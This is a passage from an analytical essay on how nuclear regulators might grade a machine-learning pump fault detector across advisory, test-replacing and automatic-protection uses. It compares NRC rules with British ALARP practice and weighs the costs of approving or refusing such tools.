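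A reviewer can therefore start by assuming that the detector never works. The decision depends on maturity and the vendor's evidence only if the risk would be too high under that assumption.

### Autonomy levels and the British test

Adelard proposes a scale of autonomy levels for AI in nuclear plants. It treats autonomy as one of several characteristics that affect whether a plant can adopt a system, along with how the system changes over time and how well the plant tolerates the system's failures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a paper on recognising unfamiliar inputs, argues that more autonomous systems need stronger assurance.

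Autonomy is separate from the NRC's second factor, because a predictive tool may only advise, while a simple temperature limit can shut down a pump. The NRC's four factors cover autonomy only indirectly, through the consequences of an incorrect action. But Iyengar's slides list levels of autonomy, along with reliability and explainability, in a framework the NRC is developing for machine learning on passive components such as pipes.

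British law instead requires an employer to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 court case, this has meant taking a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose the pump vendor would open its files for £20,000. If the plant keeps its periodic test, reviewing the files would reduce the risk very little, and the licensee could reasonably decline. But if the plant wants to drop the test, it will rely on the detector to catch a worn pump before it causes an accident, and £20,000 is a small price for evidence about that detector.

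The test can also favour the package. If a cheap early-warning tool would noticeably reduce risk, a British licensee may need a good reason not to install it. Dropping the periodic test is harder to justify, because British safety regulators generally reject the argument that a licensee may remove an existing safeguard when the savings outweigh the added risk. They call this argument "reverse ALARP" (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"). In the example above, a British licensee would probably have to aim for a miss rate of 5 percent, while a US licensee might be able to argue for 15 percent.

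### One package in three uses

| | Advice on a water-treatment pump | Replacing tests of a component cooling pump | Automatic switch to a spare cooling pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment category | RISC-4 | RISC-1 or RISC-3 | RISC-1 |
| Function | Diagnostic | Diagnostic | Diagnostic |
| Result of a failure | An avoidable repair | A bad pump stays in service | A good pump stops, or a bad one keeps running |
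| Maturity | Novel | Novel | Novel |
| Autonomy | Advises | Advises | Acts |

The software, its function and its maturity are the same in all three columns. Autonomy is also the same in the first two uses, because in both the detector only sends messages. The differences are the pump and what the plant has given up in exchange for the detector.

In the tables below, "rule" marks a requirement in existing US regulations, and "inferred" marks one that no regulation spells out but that the evidence on testing, suppliers and backups supports.

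### Advice on a pump with no safety role

The water-treatment pump can fail without tripping the reactor or affecting any safety equipment.

| Question | Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews it? | The licensee, with a short 50.59 screening where the change needs one | Rule |
| What must the supplier provide? | The intended use, and a statement that the product contains a trained model | Inferred |
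| Which tests? | A few months alongside the existing alarms, to count false alarms | Inferred |
| What limits reliance? | No connection to pump controls; the fixed alarms stay | Inferred |
| How are updates controlled? | The vendor gives notice of each new model, and the plant records the version | Inferred |
| What gap leads to refusal? | The package opens an unprotected route into systems covered by the cybersecurity rule | Rule |

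Demanding the training data here would add cost without making the plant safer. The only serious ground for refusal is unrelated to how well the detector works. An NRC manager at the May meeting also said the agency may look at cybersecurity when it considers condition monitoring.

Participants at that meeting discussed what "regulatory hook" the NRC has for monitoring equipment that is not safety-related. The NRC replied that it was preparing for applications that use monitoring to meet regulatory requirements, especially for inservice testing. The water-treatment pump would therefore probably never come to the NRC's attention, which is reasonable as long as the use stays the same.

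### Replacing tests of a safety-related pump

Pumps in the inservice testing programme normally need a test every three months. In the test Godbole and colleagues describe, staff run the pump for at least two minutes under stable conditions. They may adjust the flow until the pressure difference across the pump is close to a reference value, then compare the flow with its own reference value. A detector that monitors the pump only during normal running may never receive data from these test conditions.

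Plants already have ways to do less testing. If a pump runs more often than every three months, staff can skip the separate test by showing that it ran under reference conditions and that they assessed the required measurements. The package's sensors and an ordinary comparison might be enough for that, without the trained detector. An industry code case, OMN-29, sets out alternative requirements for monitoring a pump's condition, and the NRC has a regulatory guide on using a plant's risk model to adjust its testing programme.

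| Question | Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews it? | The NRC, before the test stops; the licensee alone if the pump is RISC-3 under an approved 50.69 programme | Rule |
| What must the supplier provide? | For RISC-1, whatever dedication needs | Rule |
| | Valid input range, results by fault type and known failures | Inferred |
| Which tests? | Enough confirmed faults of each listed type to support the claimed miss rate | Inferred |
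| What limits reliance? | For RISC-3, some periodic inspection and testing continues | Rule |
| | For RISC-1, the old test continues at a longer interval | Inferred |
| How are updates controlled? | The plant repeats its tests on every new model and returns to the NRC if the results undermine its permission | Inferred |
| What gap leads to refusal? | Nobody can establish the valid input range, or there are too few confirmed faults | Inferred |

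The NRC's two studies of machine learning for pumps are far from enough to support this use. Both are technical letter reports, which the NRC's *Technical Letter Reports* describes as "neither regulation nor guidance". Villarreal and colleagues introduced each malfunction instantly and trained their detector only at full power. They were uncertain how their fault classifier would respond to a fault that developed more slowly, as seal wear usually does.

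Godbole and colleagues increased their leak gradually, but over minutes, and their data also came from a simulator. A reviewer would ask why, in some tests, the network's estimate began to rise before the leak did. The team suggested that the network might have learned to recognise early signs, but they had scripted the leak, so it is hard to see what in the simulated plant could have given a warning. A reviewer would also ask whether the network received the simulator's flag for the leak as an input, because the list of variables for the models includes it. If it did, its accuracy would mean little for a real pump, which has no such flag.

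The study also compared the network with simpler methods. Linear regression, which multiplies each reading by a fixed number and adds up the results, was wrong by 0.07 to 0.09 gallons a minute on the small leaks, compared with about 0.02 for the network. The study cites a limit of 10 gallons a minute for leaks of this kind, so the difference would rarely affect a decision. An engineer can also read every number in a linear model, so a licensee that wants to replace a test should ask the vendor whether a linear model would work nearly as well.

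The vendor's count of past successes also needs careful interpretation. Curtiss-Wright told the May meeting that most of its software's alarms come from bad or unreliable instruments. Finding those is useful, but finding even a hundred of them doesn't show that the software can recognise a worn seal.

### An input to an automatic protective action

Suppose the detector can stop a component cooling pump and start its spare without waiting for a person. A maintenance engineer could tolerate one false alarm per pump per year, but here that rate is a serious problem. If each pump has a real fault once in ten years, the detector would stop a healthy pump ten times for every faulty one.

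| Question | Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews it? | The NRC, through a licence amendment if the change meets any of the 50.59 criteria, as it very likely would | Rule |
| What must the supplier provide? | Development under Appendix B, or successful dedication | Rule |
| | Access to the training data and test records | Inferred |
| Which tests? | Tests of the whole system, including its response time and its behaviour when parts fail | Rule |
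| | Statistical evidence for both missed faults and false stops | Inferred |
| What limits reliance? | A conventional system that can act without the detector and block a dangerous command | Inferred |
| How are updates controlled? | The licensee evaluates every change before making it | Rule |
| | The model stays frozen between approved versions | Inferred |
| What gap leads to refusal? | Safety depends on the detector being right | Inferred |

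Protection systems also have to meet standards that are hard for a trained detector to meet. IEEE 603, which the NRC's regulations cite, calls for protection signals to come from direct measurements of the relevant quantity as far as practical. A trained detector infers its "seal fault" score from several measurements, so the licensee would have to explain why a flow sensor, which measures low flow directly, could not do the job.

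Even conventional digital controls have only recently reached safety systems at US plants. RTO Insider's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* page reports that the NRC approved the first digital conversion of a plant's safety controls, at Limerick in Pennsylvania. That approval helps a vendor of ordinary digital equipment more than it helps a vendor who can't say how its AI model will behave between test points.

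The licensee could request a narrower approval that lets the detector start the spare pump but never stop the running one. A false alarm would then only cause an unnecessary start. The licensee would have to show that the extra start does no harm, for example that the emergency generators can power both pumps. The existing low-flow signal would still handle a pump that actually fails. This design would be much easier to review, because most of the review would concern wiring and electrical loads instead of the model.

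### NEI's case and the objections to it

Slider and Voelsing called a graded and flexible framework "critical". They argued that there are many kinds of AI, that plants use them in very different ways, and that regulation should encourage innovation that benefits safety and efficiency. The pump package supports the first two points. One fixed set of requirements would be either far too demanding for the water-treatment pump or dangerously lax for the automatic switch.

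The NRC seems to agree with much of this. At the May meeting, Juan Peralta of the NRC said the agency's goal was to be flexible and provide a framework for licensees to use. NEI's *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews* describes a draft NRC strategy that takes a graded approach to the agency's own work, matching staff resources to the risk of each application to raise a reactor's power. But the agency is also under pressure from an executive order to shorten its reviews, which is a reason for some caution, because a regulator can use a graded approach as an excuse to review less.

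Few people would object to grading itself, but it is harder to judge whether a low grade will still be right two years after the purchase.

A plant may come to rely on a tool without deciding to. Suppose the package starts as an early warning for the component cooling pumps. After two good years, the plant stops its weekly vibration rounds, and the technician who did them retires. The plant still runs the periodic test, but between tests only the detector monitors the pumps. The software has not changed, and nothing has triggered a new review.

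A supporter of grading can reply that this is a failure to regrade, and that the grade should depend on what the plant stops doing. The licensee would then have to review the package again before it cancels a round, cuts a post or lengthens an interval because of the detector. That rule is sensible for existing plants, but it doesn't work for a new plant that never had the rounds. TerraPower told the May meeting that it intends to meet the new OM-2 testing code at its Wyoming plant through continuous condition monitoring, with maintenance engineers setting maintenance times from the data. It hopes eventually to monitor nine units from one place. A plant like this relies on monitoring from its first day, so its monitoring tools for important equipment should start with a high grade.

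Several low-graded tools can also do more harm together than any one alone. Suppose one tool detects a fault, another finds the repair procedure and a third schedules the work. Each is wrong 5 percent of the time, and each got a low grade because a person was supposed to catch its errors at the next step. If the next step is another tool, that check is missing. The chance that at least one of the three tools is wrong is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent, if their errors are independent.

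The equipment categories have a similar weakness. Before a plant relaxes its treatment of RISC-3 equipment, engineers typically multiply the failure rates of all that equipment in the risk model by about three to five at once, and check that the overall risk stays acceptable. Suppose two cooling pumps are each unfit for service 1 percent of the time, independently, so both are unfit 0.01 percent of the time. Tripling both rates raises that to 0.09 percent. But if the same detector monitors both pumps and can't detect the kind of wear they share, both could be unfit up to 1 percent of the time, far more than the tripling allowed for.

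Grading the tools as a group solves both problems. The licensee can rerun the risk model assuming that every tool built on the same AI model fails at once, then give all of those tools the resulting grade. This takes some work but doesn't require access to the AI model. The licensee does need to know which tools share a model, and perhaps only the vendors know that.

The hardest objection to answer is that the licensee often doesn't know whether the method is mature, even though it knows how important the pump is and what happens if the detector is wrong. At the May meeting, Metroscope claimed in its slides "90% reliability in steam cycles" for its diagnostic technology, but a buyer can't grade a tool from that figure without knowing which faults the vendor counted. Vendors also have a commercial interest in calling their methods "proven".

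A regulator can reduce this problem by assuming the worst when information is missing. A tool counts as novel until the vendor shows otherwise, and the risk calculation uses a miss rate of 100 percent until someone provides evidence for a lower one. This gives the vendor a reason to disclose more. The default fails only when the licensee doesn't know that the product contains a trained model, or when the vendor is mistaken about what its model can do.

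On balance, the objections justify attaching conditions to NEI's framework but not rejecting it. NEI's case is strongest where the old test or alarm remains, because the plant can then tolerate a detector that doesn't work. It is much weaker where the detector replaces that test or alarm. In EPRI Journal's *EPRI Quick Guides Drive Smarter Maintenance in Nuclear Plants*, EPRI's Mike Taylor says continuous monitoring can move a plant away from calendar-based maintenance "without increasing risk". That may be true of a particular pump and tool, but a licensee has to show it for both.

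### What a refusal costs

Rejecting a tool can also leave a plant less safe. Argonne National Laboratory noted unnecessary pump overhauls, and workers could have fitted a part wrongly during any of them.

Suppose a plant overhauls each of ten pumps every two years, and one overhaul in 50 introduces a serious fault. Overhauls then introduce 0.1 serious faults a year. With a detector, the plant could overhaul each pump only when needed, about every five years, which would cut introduced faults to 0.04 a year. But the longer gaps would also allow more wear, causing, say, 0.3 extra faults a year, and the detector has to catch these early enough for a repair.

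| Share of wear faults the detector catches | Introduced faults a year | Missed wear faults a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector, fixed schedule | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

If the detector catches 80 percent of the faults, the two arrangements are equally good. If it catches 90 percent and the reviewer rejects it because nobody can prove 95, the plant keeps the worse arrangement. Rejecting it would be right if it caught only 70 percent. These figures are invented, but a licensee could work out the break-even point for its own pumps from its maintenance records. That point is a better standard for the evidence to meet than the highest reliability a reviewer can think of.

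Regulators have an incentive to refuse too often. If an approved detector misses a fault and a pump fails, investigators will ask who approved it, but probably nobody will find out if a rejected detector would have caught a fault. Regulators could correct for this by requiring a reviewer who rejects a tool to compare it with what the plant will do instead, including the faults that current maintenance causes or misses.

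The reviewer can also reject the package only as a replacement for the test, name the missing evidence, and leave the plant free to use the package for early warning. The licensee can apply again when it has recorded enough confirmed faults.
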